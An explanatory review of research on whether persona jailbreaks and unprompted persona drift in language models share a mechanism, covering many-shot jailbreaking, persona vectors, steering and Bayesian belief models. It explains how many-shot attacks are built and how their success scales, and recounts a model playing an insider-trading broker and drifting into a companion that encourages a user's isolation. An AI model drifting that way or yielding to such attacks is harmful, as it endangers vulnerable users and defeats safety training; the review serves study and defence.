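# Do persona jailbreaks and unprompted persona drift in language models share a mechanism?

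## What are persona jailbreaks and persona drift, and what would make them one mechanism?

A large language model is a program that continues text. In the later stages of training, developers teach the models behind chat products to answer as a character that is helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with serious harm, which researchers call the Assistant. A persona is any character the model can act as, with its own traits, style and values. In a persona jailbreak, a user deliberately moves the model into a persona other than the Assistant to obtain harmful output. In persona drift, the model moves away from the Assistant during a conversation in which nobody is attacking it.

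Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded an example of each with the same model, Qwen 3 32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes with open weights. In one conversation the opening message ordered the model to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. The model took the part at once and gave unethical advice for several turns. In another, a user wrote about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to tell anyone about. Nobody asked for a role. Over many turns the model came to present itself as the one companion who understood. It endorsed the user's plan to live off-grid, promised to stay forever when the user swore off talking to anyone else, and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. (People or another language model wrote the user's side, so the conversations are staged, though the replies are real.)

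Both transcripts contain replies that the Assistant should not give, but otherwise they have little in common on the surface. The broker's role is described in the first line, while the companion's develops without anyone describing it. The attack's success can also be measured clearly, by how often the answers are harmful. When Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 persona jailbreaks on three open models, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Drift has no comparable measure, because it isn't defined by harm. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, reports drift across 23 models from 10 organisations, mainly in how the models describe themselves and in their tone, and a change of tone need not harm anyone.

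Papers use "persona drift" in different ways. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for a growing departure from an assigned role, such as a character in a simulation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses it for gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified. Lu and colleagues use it more broadly and count a single jailbreak, slow escalation by a user, and conversations that go wrong by themselves as three sources of drift. In that broad sense, jailbreaks and drift would share a mechanism by definition, so the question is open only if "drift" is limited to cases with no attacker.

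The narrow sense is awkward because it depends on the user's intentions, and the model has access only to the user's words. A patient attacker and a lonely person could in principle type the same sentences, and the network would then process them the same way. The question of a shared mechanism is interesting because attackers usually give the model orders, while lonely people usually confide in it.

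### How one model comes to hold many characters

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) until it predicts well how documents continue, using an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. To predict what people write, the model needs some representation of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A model that had only been pre-trained continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Pre-training involves such predictions about millions of real and invented people, so the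 resulting model can write as any number of them.

At this stage none of the characters is the default, and the model will act as an assistant only if its prompt looks like the transcript of one. In 2021 Askell and colleagues achieved this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the real request. Post-training, the second stage, makes these examples unnecessary. Developers adjust the model's weights using dialogues between a user and an Assistant, so that the Assistant's responses are helpful, accurate and harmless.

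According to the persona selection model, as Marks and colleagues describe it, this second stage, post-training, picks out and refines one character from the existing repertoire, and that character's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, which makes sense even though Hamlet is not real. The essay credits the idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous janus (both 2022), Hubinger and colleagues and Shanahan and colleagues (both 2023), Byrnes (2024), and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025). Nostalgebraist's version is directly relevant to drift. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* summarises it, post-training never defines the Assistant coherently, leaving an underspecified fictional character whose gaps are filled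 by patterns from the training data.

If that is right, the other characters are still there after post-training. Ordering a model to play a criminal and confiding in it at length as an isolated user might then both make some other character more likely to speak. This is the best reason to expect one mechanism, but it deserves some suspicion. Much of the behavioural evidence for the persona selection model was already known when Marks and colleagues wrote their essay, so the theory explains it after the fact. Jack Lindsey co-wrote both that essay and *The Assistant Axis*, which the essay cites in support. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is, and they discuss attacks that fit it badly. Strings of apparent gibberish, found by automated optimisation, can make a model comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues treat these as exploiting bugs in the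 model without changing its character. They also cite work that finds a small share of internal features, under 1% in one setting, that exist only after post-training and often concern refusal. A jailbreak could conceivably affect refusal without changing the character.

### The prompt, and what happens inside the model

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it gets information about a particular conversation only from the prompt. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and every message so far, including the model's own replies.

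A model's behaviour can still change a great deal with the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In the classic form, a user puts worked examples, known as shots, before the real question. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used shots that each ask whether the model would say a given statement and supply a yes or a no, with all the answers fitting one personality, such as a narcissist's. After enough of these, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answers new questions as the narcissist would. The change is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off, and the evidence for the personality grows less than proportionally with the number of shots, following a power law. An ordinary conversation contains no prepared examples, but each of the model's own replies is an example of how its current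 persona talks, so once the persona starts to drift, its replies may act as shots for further drift.

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of several thousand numbers, and each of its dozens of layers adds to the values in that list. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many character traits correspond to directions in that space. Chen and colleagues named these directions persona vectors in 2025.

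Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. They write a prompt that brings out a trait, such as rudeness, and another that suppresses it, and have the model respond to the same situations under both. A second model grades the responses, and the researchers keep only those that show what the prompt asked for and make sense. They average the activations over each group and subtract:

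v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The projection of a new activation h on v measures how far h lies along the trait, and it equals the inner product ⟨h, v⟩ when v has length one. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model writes, so that h becomes h + m·v. If the trait is rudeness, for example, the answers grow ruder even though the prompt is unchanged. A projection could track something incidental, so steering is used to test whether the direction affects behaviour.

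Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to 17 snapshots from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, looking for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, though humour lagged far behind the others. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished, post-trained model. This is implied by the persona selection model, according to which post-training elicits characters that are already present. The group is at EPFL in Switzerland and shares no author with the Anthropic essay, but the result rests on only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 means they point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated), so two directions can differ considerably and still steer the same trait.

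### Three meanings of "the same mechanism"

Similar behaviour is poor evidence of a similar cause, and sometimes no evidence at all. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same law for every input at a given delay. No number of trials can tell them apart by their inputs and outputs at that delay, but recording a single internal unit separates them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The same group trained 30 networks to 100% accuracy on one task. The smallest set of units that could perform the task had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These comparisons are between different networks, whereas the broker and the companion came from the same weights, which makes reuse of a mechanism more likely but does not guarantee it. *Many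 Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that the same component of a language model can carry entirely different signals when the wording of the prompt changes.

The word "mechanism" is also too loose. Cognitive scientists often follow David Marr in distinguishing the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this scheme to AI. Persona jailbreaks and persona drift could be the same at any one of Marr's levels and differ at another.

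Persona jailbreaks and persona drift could share a mechanism if both come from the same computation, in which the model treats the prompt as evidence about who is speaking. Bigelow and colleagues formalize this with Bayes' rule. Each character starts with some prior probability, the text favours some characters over others, and the two contributions add on a log scale. In their account, steering shifts the prior. A jailbreak that orders the model to play a criminal would supply one strong piece of evidence, while drift over twenty turns of confession would come from many weak ones.

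The shared-mechanism account would gain support if a formula fitted to jailbreaks predicted the turn at which an ordinary conversation drifts, and if a push of fixed size towards the Assistant delayed both the jailbreak and the drift by the amount the formula gives. It would fail if conversations drifted merely because they were long, whatever people talked about. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* recounts a similar explanation from Li and colleagues (2024), who suggested that drift comes from attention decay, in which the opening instructions lose weight as later text accumulates. That would be forgetting, which is a different computation from inference. Drift that vanished at the first change of subject would also be a problem for the account, since one turn should not cancel the evidence from twenty.

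Almost any shift in behaviour can be explained afterwards as a response to strong evidence, so this test is only meaningful if researchers decide how strong the evidence is before they look at the outcome. The persona selection model does at least yield a testable prediction. Marks and colleagues discuss models that become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, but stay well-behaved when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Requested behaviour is weak evidence about character. If prompts work like training in this respect, a role the user asked for should wear off more easily than one the model drifted into without being asked.

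One version of the claim is that persona jailbreaks and persona drift move the model's activations in the same direction. For instance, both might move them away from the default Assistant along the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, which runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default Assistant. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) reports a similar test among jailbreaks. They extracted a vector from one class of jailbreak and subtracted it while the model answered others that had previously succeeded. With every vector they tried, the average success rate fell below 14%, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector of the same length. The corresponding experiment for drift would extract a direction only from jailbroken conversations and use it to try to stop drift in ordinary ones, again with a random control. It would count against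 the claim if the ordinary conversations still drifted, or if they had drifted without moving along that direction.

A shared fall in projection is much weaker support for a shared mechanism than a successful transfer of this kind. Projection onto an axis from "everything else" to "the Assistant" will fall for most departures from the Assistant, including ones that have nothing else in common. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the Assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. They also say that treating the Assistant as a single straight direction is probably a simplification. Even an exact match would show only that the two conversations ended up in the same region of activation space, which a model can reach by inference in one case and by forgetting in the other.

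The most demanding claim is that the same parts of the network produce both persona jailbreaks and drift. Attention heads, the units in each layer that bring information from earlier text to the current position, are plausible candidates. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced six traits in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each model, three heads within a single layer contributed most to every trait, and steering only those three produced large increases in trait scores. They elicited the traits with explicit system prompts, which resembles the broker case and not the companion case. Testing whether drift depends on the same heads would require disabling them during long conversations and seeing whether drift stops.

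If jailbreaks and drift used the same components, researchers would still need to check whether unrelated tasks use them too. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three attention heads that all six of its unrelated tasks share. One is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on an uninformative token. Heads like these would appear in both jailbreaks and drift without showing that the two share a distinct mechanism. The method used to remove components also matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

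A negative result is even harder to interpret, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on a simple logical function and found many circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds similar redundancy in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and compares it to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts perform the same function. If jailbreaks and drift used different attention heads, that would refute the claim that they share components, but not the claims that they share a computation or a direction.

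## How do repeated examples change a model's behaviour, and why is the curve a power law?

Bigelow and colleagues used examples in the prompt to make a small model answer like a narcissist. The same procedure becomes an attack when the examples show an assistant helping with harmful requests. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how effective this attack is. The attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant answers questions that a safety-trained model would refuse, and ends it with a real question of the same kind. The attack became practical only in 2023, when developers extended the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. The attacker also needs access to the model through a programming interface, because products like ChatGPT don't let users insert invented turns.

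Anil and colleagues attacked five models, all from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They tested three kinds of behaviour. For the first, they used requests for help with violence, deception, discrimination or illegal goods. For the second, they used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. For the third, they used innocent questions, with examples that showed an assistant insulting the user.

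Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the questions about deception after one example, 6% after 16, 37% after 64 and 73% after 205. The rate was lowest for questions about violence, at 39% after 205 examples, and it was still rising at that length, nearly 70,000 tokens. Claude 2.0 produced insults more than half the time after only about eight examples. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the psychopath's answer almost every time after about 128 examples. A separate part of the team repeated the attack on a public benchmark, with its own code, and got harmful answers from Claude 2.0 31% of the time with 128 examples. The best automated attack that the benchmark's makers had tried on that model succeeded 2% of the time.

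The examples did not have to match the final question if they were varied enough. Examples about discrimination alone did not get the model to help with deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This fits the idea that varied examples change the character that answers, while a narrow set teaches only a narrow habit. The varied examples could also have taught a general habit of answering whatever the user asks.

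### The formula

Counting harmful answers is a blunt way to measure this, because the count stays at zero while the underlying probability climbs from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, of a harmful response. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability P that the model gives to that response:

NLL = −ln P, so that P = e^(−NLL)

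A response that the model is certain to give has an NLL of zero, and every additional unit divides the probability by about 2.7. For a response of many tokens, the NLL is the sum over the tokens. The average NLL of the harmful responses fell with the number of examples n according to a power law:

NLL = C · n^(−a)

C is the NLL after one example, and the exponent a determines how quickly the NLL falls with further examples. Taking logarithms gives ln NLL = ln C − a · ln n, so plotting NLL against n on logarithmic scales produces a straight line with intercept ln C and slope −a.

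In an invented case with C = 8 and a = 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples always halves the NLL. The NLL is 8 after one example, which gives the response a probability of 0.03%. The probability rises to 1.8% after four examples, 13.5% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. The line on the logarithmic plot is straight, but someone who looked only at the answers would think that nothing was happening and then that the model had suddenly changed its behaviour.

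The table adds two variations, one with C doubled and the other with the original C and half the exponent.

| Examples in the prompt | C = 8, a = 0.5 | C = 16, a = 0.5 | C = 8, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C moves every entry down by one row, so the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result. Multiplying C by a factor f multiplies the number of examples by f^(1/a), so an attacker with a long enough context window can still get any result. Halving the exponent is a much better defence, because reaching 61% would then take 65,536 examples.

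The formula in the paper adds a third constant, K, to the right-hand side. The NLL approaches K as the number of examples grows without limit, so K caps the probability at e^(−K). With K = 1, for instance, no number of examples would bring the probability above 37%. A larger K or an exponent near zero would stop the attack at any length, and Anil and colleagues name these as the two goals of a real defence.

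The invented numbers best match the yes-or-no questions, where the whole response is a single word. For full-length harmful answers, the measured NLLs are roughly 400 to 560 over the range from one example to 64. A probability of e^(−400) is effectively zero. The model still gave harmful answers to over a third of the deception questions at 64 examples, because a harmful answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways and the NLL covers only one of them. A formula that fits the NLL therefore does not directly give the harmful-answer rate.

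### Harmless tasks, larger models and newer ones

Anil and colleagues also found power laws in six ordinary question-answering tests, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. They ran these tests on the pre-trained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, so the curves for harmless tasks come from a model without safety training and the curves for harmful ones from a model with it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, says the pattern appears to be a general property of in-context learning. The paper is more cautious. It treats the pattern, a resemblance only in the shape of the curves, as some evidence for the hypothesis that the attack and ordinary learning from examples work by related mechanisms.

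A power law describes the curve well over the measured range, but other formulas describe it about as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to seven instruction-trained models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The formulas were a power law, a variant that stays finite when there are no examples, an S-shaped logistic curve, and a formula derived from Bayes' rule. Their average errors lay between 0.160 and 0.168, relative to the size of the quantity they were predicting, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula is relevant to the idea that a model updates a belief about who is speaking, but it did not fit clearly better than the others.

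On several harmless tasks, the improvement stops or reverses. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested Google's Gemini models on algebra and reports that accuracy levelled off at around ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50. In *AdapShot* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model answered 86% of questions correctly with about 60 well-chosen examples and 68% with a fixed 256. Arora and colleagues saw many models deteriorate near the end of their context windows, so they left out the last tenth of the data. Accuracy doesn't always track NLL, so none of this refutes the power law, but it makes extrapolating to thousands of examples risky.

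Whether a larger model picks up a behaviour faster from examples depends on the behaviour. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks and so needed fewer examples, which suggested that larger models were more vulnerable. In an appendix, they report results for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula that best described two harmless tests had an exponent that did not depend on size, and size changed only the level that the curve approached. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

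The results hardest to reconcile with the power law come from newer models. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They counted harmful answers to 50 clearly harmful requests rather than measuring the NLL. When an adversarial instruction preceded the examples, the success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text did about as well.

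If the contents of the examples hardly matter, the model cannot be learning harmful behaviour from them. But Kim and colleagues' prompts began with an instruction that already pushed the model towards misbehaviour. With a safe instruction in its place, the models resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Kim and colleagues may therefore have measured how a long prompt weakens a model's resistance to an explicit order, rather than the effect of a hundred consistent examples without one. Unlike the other group, they found no clear advantage in mixing topics, which they suggest might be because they used existing public examples.

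*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. The models were given arithmetic problems, along with examples meant to make them answer wrongly, such as by giving 42 for every sum. Their instructions told them to ignore the text containing the examples. As the models did more reasoning, the attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, though in some it rose first. The effect was clear only where the rules were unambiguous. With requests for harmful information, attackers using other methods could often find a wording that the rules did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning did not reliably help. These models and those tested by Kim and colleagues all date from 2024, so we don't know from these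 measurements how steep the curve is for the models of 2026.

### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked both constants while a model went through its usual post-training, first supervised learning on good dialogues and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both stages raised C, so a harmful answer became less likely at the start of the curve, but neither reduced the exponent. They saw no significant change in K.

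They then trained a model against the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten bad examples, always followed by a good response, and tested it with up to 30. C rose again and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on such prompts gave the same result. In the invented example, all this training moves a model from the first column of the table to the second. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks can lower C and move the model back.

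Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful answers and of three unpleasant personality traits, but enough examples still produced these behaviours.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. (Nina Panickssery is also an author of the original paper, so the replication is not fully independent.) They confirmed the power law on four sets of examples, three with harmful answers and one with insults, using up to 48 examples in the prompt. Two language models judged the untreated model's replies to the longest prompts. They considered only 3% to 4% of the replies appropriate on the insults, and between 54% and 79% on the three harmful sets.

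Their first defence was input sanitization. Special markers show a chat model whether the user or the assistant is speaking, and a company that hosts a model can remove these markers from whatever the user types. The attacker then has to invent substitutes. With sanitization alone, replies were appropriate 99% or 100% of the time on the three harmful sets, but only 27% to 46% of the time on the insults.

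The second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mix of normal conversations and attacks that end in a proper response. Half of the attacks used invented speaker labels. After this training, at least 96% of the replies were appropriate on every set. The slope on the insults went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is flat. On the other sets it was close to flat or slightly positive, except for one set of harmful questions where it was still −0.011. Anil and colleagues had seen the intercept rise, but here the intercept on the insults was 0.35, close to the 0.37 of the model without this training on sanitized input. The model could learn a harmless number pattern from examples as well as before.

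Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the invented speaker labels in their training data, without which the training did not generalize. The range of attack lengths may matter as much. They trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested on up to 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. A flat slope is less impressive within the range of lengths covered in training than beyond it. Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, for the set where a slope remained. They stayed within 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's limit, although Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 at sixteen times that length. The experiment shows that safety training can change the exponent in one small model, but not that the change lasts at the lengths where many-shot attacks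 are strongest.

In a much simpler defence, Anil and colleagues placed a short warning before and after a prompt with 205 bad examples, which cut the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt instead lowered it only to 54%. A few sentences of instruction can therefore cancel nearly all of the effect of 205 examples.

### Where the curve might come from

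An induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a text has mentioned Linda Marsh and then reaches "Linda" again, the head raises the probability of "Marsh". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token a record of the token before it, which lets the induction head find the "Marsh" that followed the earlier "Linda". A looser version of the same operation could match a question with earlier questions of its kind and copy the manner of their answers. This would explain why examples of harmful compliance and examples of trivia produce curves of the same shape.

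Anil and colleagues worked out mathematically what such a mechanism would do. In their simplified model, the early layers condense each example onto its last token. One attention head then spreads its attention evenly over those last tokens and passes on the average of what it finds:

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here vᵢ is what the head would pass on if it attended only to example i. The later layers use h to answer the question. If the examples are a random sample, h varies around a long-run average, and the size of its deviations shrinks like 1/√n. Deviations in opposite directions cancel out in the average success rate, leaving an effect that depends on the square of the deviation, which shrinks like 1/n. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. The marker at the start of the text leads to the same exponent, because the head always gives it some attention,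 and that share also falls roughly like 1/n as examples accumulate.

The derivation is sound for the simplified model, and it shows that a power law needs no explanation in terms of safety or character. Anil and colleagues conjecture that real models work this way, but they left the test for later work. The size of the exponent is also a problem. For full-length harmful answers, the NLL falls from at most about 560 to about 400 as the number of examples increases 64-fold, which implies an exponent of around 0.1 or less if K is zero. A large K could reconcile this with an exponent of 1, but the points would then no longer lie on a straight line in the logarithmic plot.

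The simplified model also differs from the Bayesian reading in how it treats additional examples. Because the head averages, more examples only make the average more precise, whereas on the Bayesian reading each one pushes the model further in the same direction. The difference would show in a prompt where half the examples show a bad assistant and half a good one, since averaging gives the same intermediate result however long the prompt is.

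Anil and colleagues provide somewhat more direct evidence that models use the examples to work out who is speaking. They replaced the speaker labels in ordinary conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". They had already computed the direction in activation space from the user's label to the assistant's. Over the first few exchanges, activations at the word replacing the assistant's label came to align with the assistant end of that direction, and those at the other word with the user end. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, which is unusual in training data. The experiment concerns a speaker's role rather than character, but it involves the same kind of inference from context.

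### Conversations without planted examples

The number n in the formula counts examples of the behaviour. An ordinary conversation starts with none, and the simple formula then gives no finite value. The variant that Arora and colleagues also tested gives a fixed starting value at zero examples, but it doesn't explain why a conversation would begin to drift either. The user's messages in the companion transcript are not examples of how an assistant behaves, so if they moved the model, they did so in a way the law does not describe. Harmless facts in a prompt can also shift a persona, which is similarly hard to explain with the law.

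The power law could matter once drift has begun, if the model's own replies then act as shots. How much it matters depends on C. With C = 8, a single bad reply gives the next one a probability of 0.03%, so one slip would almost never start a chain. If the behaviour is only a slightly warmer tone, with C = 1 and the same exponent, one such reply makes the next 37% likely, four make it 61% likely, and sixteen make it 78% likely. This kind of feedback is plausible for small changes that the model nearly makes anyway, and a series of them could take a conversation a long way. This is extrapolation, because Anil and colleagues used shuffled, unrelated examples of one fixed behaviour and did not test examples that become gradually worse or that the model wrote itself.

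The feedback would also work in the other direction. The early replies in an ordinary conversation are examples of the Assistant behaving normally, and if examples count, many of them should keep the persona stable. Ackerman and Panickssery provide a little evidence for this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long conversations in which the earlier replies were all appropriate, some of them taken from a public collection of real chats, and neither the original nor the fine-tuned model ever gave a truly inappropriate answer. However, the conversations were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the judges looked for inappropriate content, so they would have missed a change in tone or self-description.

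Sanitization would not help against drift, because the assistant markers in a real conversation are genuine and there are no false ones to remove. Fine-tuning might help. If a model's own replies cause drift in the same way that planted replies make an attack work, a model fine-tuned to stop following bad examples should also drift less in long conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test this, but their fine-tuned model would be a natural place to start.

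## Can the curve be read as a model updating its belief about who it is?

The power law describes how quickly examples change a model's answers, but it does not refer to personas. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, a model assigns each persona a probability of being the next speaker and updates these probabilities as it reads the prompt. Researchers call these probabilities beliefs, without implying that the model is aware of them.

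Bayes' rule gives the correct revision, and it is easiest to follow using odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of its alternative. Suppose that before any examples the odds are 55 to 1 that the speaker is the Assistant rather than a narcissist. The prompt then shows a reply that the narcissist would give 90% of the time and the Assistant 10% of the time. The narcissist is nine times as likely to give this reply, so the odds fall to about 6 to 1. After a second such reply, the probability that the speaker is the narcissist is about 60%.

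Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms:

ln(odds after the examples) = ln(odds before) + ln(likelihood ratio of the examples)

Log-odds of zero mean that both hypotheses are equally likely, and log-odds of −4 mean odds of about 55 to 1 against the narcissist. Log-odds L correspond to a probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. If examples raise L steadily, P hardly moves while L is far below zero, climbs quickly as L passes zero, and levels off near 1.

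### The belief dynamics model

Real models usually need more than two examples, and each one counts for less than the one before. Under the strict rule, N independent examples supply N times the evidence of one. Bigelow and colleagues multiply this total by a discount, N^(−α), so that the evidence grows only as N^(1−α). They also add a term for steering, which gives the belief dynamics model:

L = a·m + b + g·N^(1−α)

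Here b is the persona's log-odds with no examples and no steering, g is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how fast the examples lose their force. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log-odds. The persona becomes more likely than its alternative when L reaches zero, at the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / g]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented model with b = −4, g = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N. The persona reaches 50% probability when 0.8·√N = 4, which happens at 25 examples. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds, the examples need to add only 3, which takes about 14 of them. Without steering, if each example is weaker evidence, with g = 0.2, it takes 400. The table gives the probability of the persona in each case.

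| Examples in the prompt | g = 0.8 | g = 0.8, steering adds 1 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 16 | 31% | 55% | 3.9% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 92% | 97% | 8.3% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Making the evidence four times weaker multiplies the crossover point by 16, while making the persona much less likely at the start (b = −8) multiplies it only by four. Neither change puts the persona out of reach, which would require g to be zero or α to reach 1, where further examples add nothing. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, which flattened the slope on insults, would correspond to a g close to zero.

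### Prompts and steering on one scale

Adding text to a prompt and adding numbers to a model's activations both change its behaviour. If their effects on the log-odds are additive, both act on the same quantity. Persona jailbreaks and persona drift would share a mechanism in the same sense if both moved these log-odds.

For the derivation, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a trait corresponds to a direction in activation space and that a persona's log-odds rise linearly with the projection on its direction. Adding m times the direction then raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so they describe steering as a change to the prior. Behaviour alone cannot settle that interpretation, because raising b by 1 produces the same curve as supplying one extra unit of evidence.

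The formula also yields a testable prediction. Steering a model towards the Assistant by a fixed amount should delay a jailbreak and a slow drift by the same factor, if both lead to the same persona and share the same b and α. Suppose steering subtracts 1 from the other persona's log-odds in the invented model. The crossover then moves from 25 examples to 39 with g = 0.8, and from 400 to 625 with g = 0.2. Both prompts have to be 56% longer, because g cancels out of the ratio.

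This avoids the problem that almost any change of behaviour can be explained as a response to strong evidence, because nobody has to decide beforehand how strong the evidence in a conversation is. The evidence would still have to arrive at a steady rate, which is unlikely in an ordinary conversation. Bigelow and colleagues used only prepared examples, so the prediction is untested for drift.

### How well the formula fits

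In their main experiment, Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, then a new question. For each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four constants to the 725 averages for each persona.

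They tested the fit by leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting the probabilities at those strengths from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The corresponding correlations for two other models of similar size were 0.98 and 0.91 (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 0.97 and 0.97 (Gemma-2-9B).

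The results also hold for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, for which Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 in an appendix. That model took on the personas after only a few examples. For traits that models already display, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. In a test without personas, where the examples mislabeled the sentiment of financial news, the correlation was still 0.96. So the formula describes learning from examples in general, and a good fit is not evidence that a persona is involved.

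These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Much of the data lies on a long plateau near 100%, where many S-shaped formulas would fit well, and the paper reports no other formula fitted to the same data. The held-out points also lie among the fitted ones, and predicting the effect of one steering strength from its neighbours is much easier than predicting the effect of an unfamiliar persona or a prompt ten times as long.

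The averaged curve doesn't show whether the model's belief moves gradually or jumps within a single conversation, which matters for drift because a user has only one conversation. If every prompt made the model switch character all at once, but after a different number of examples each time, the average over 100 prompts would still be a smooth S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data.

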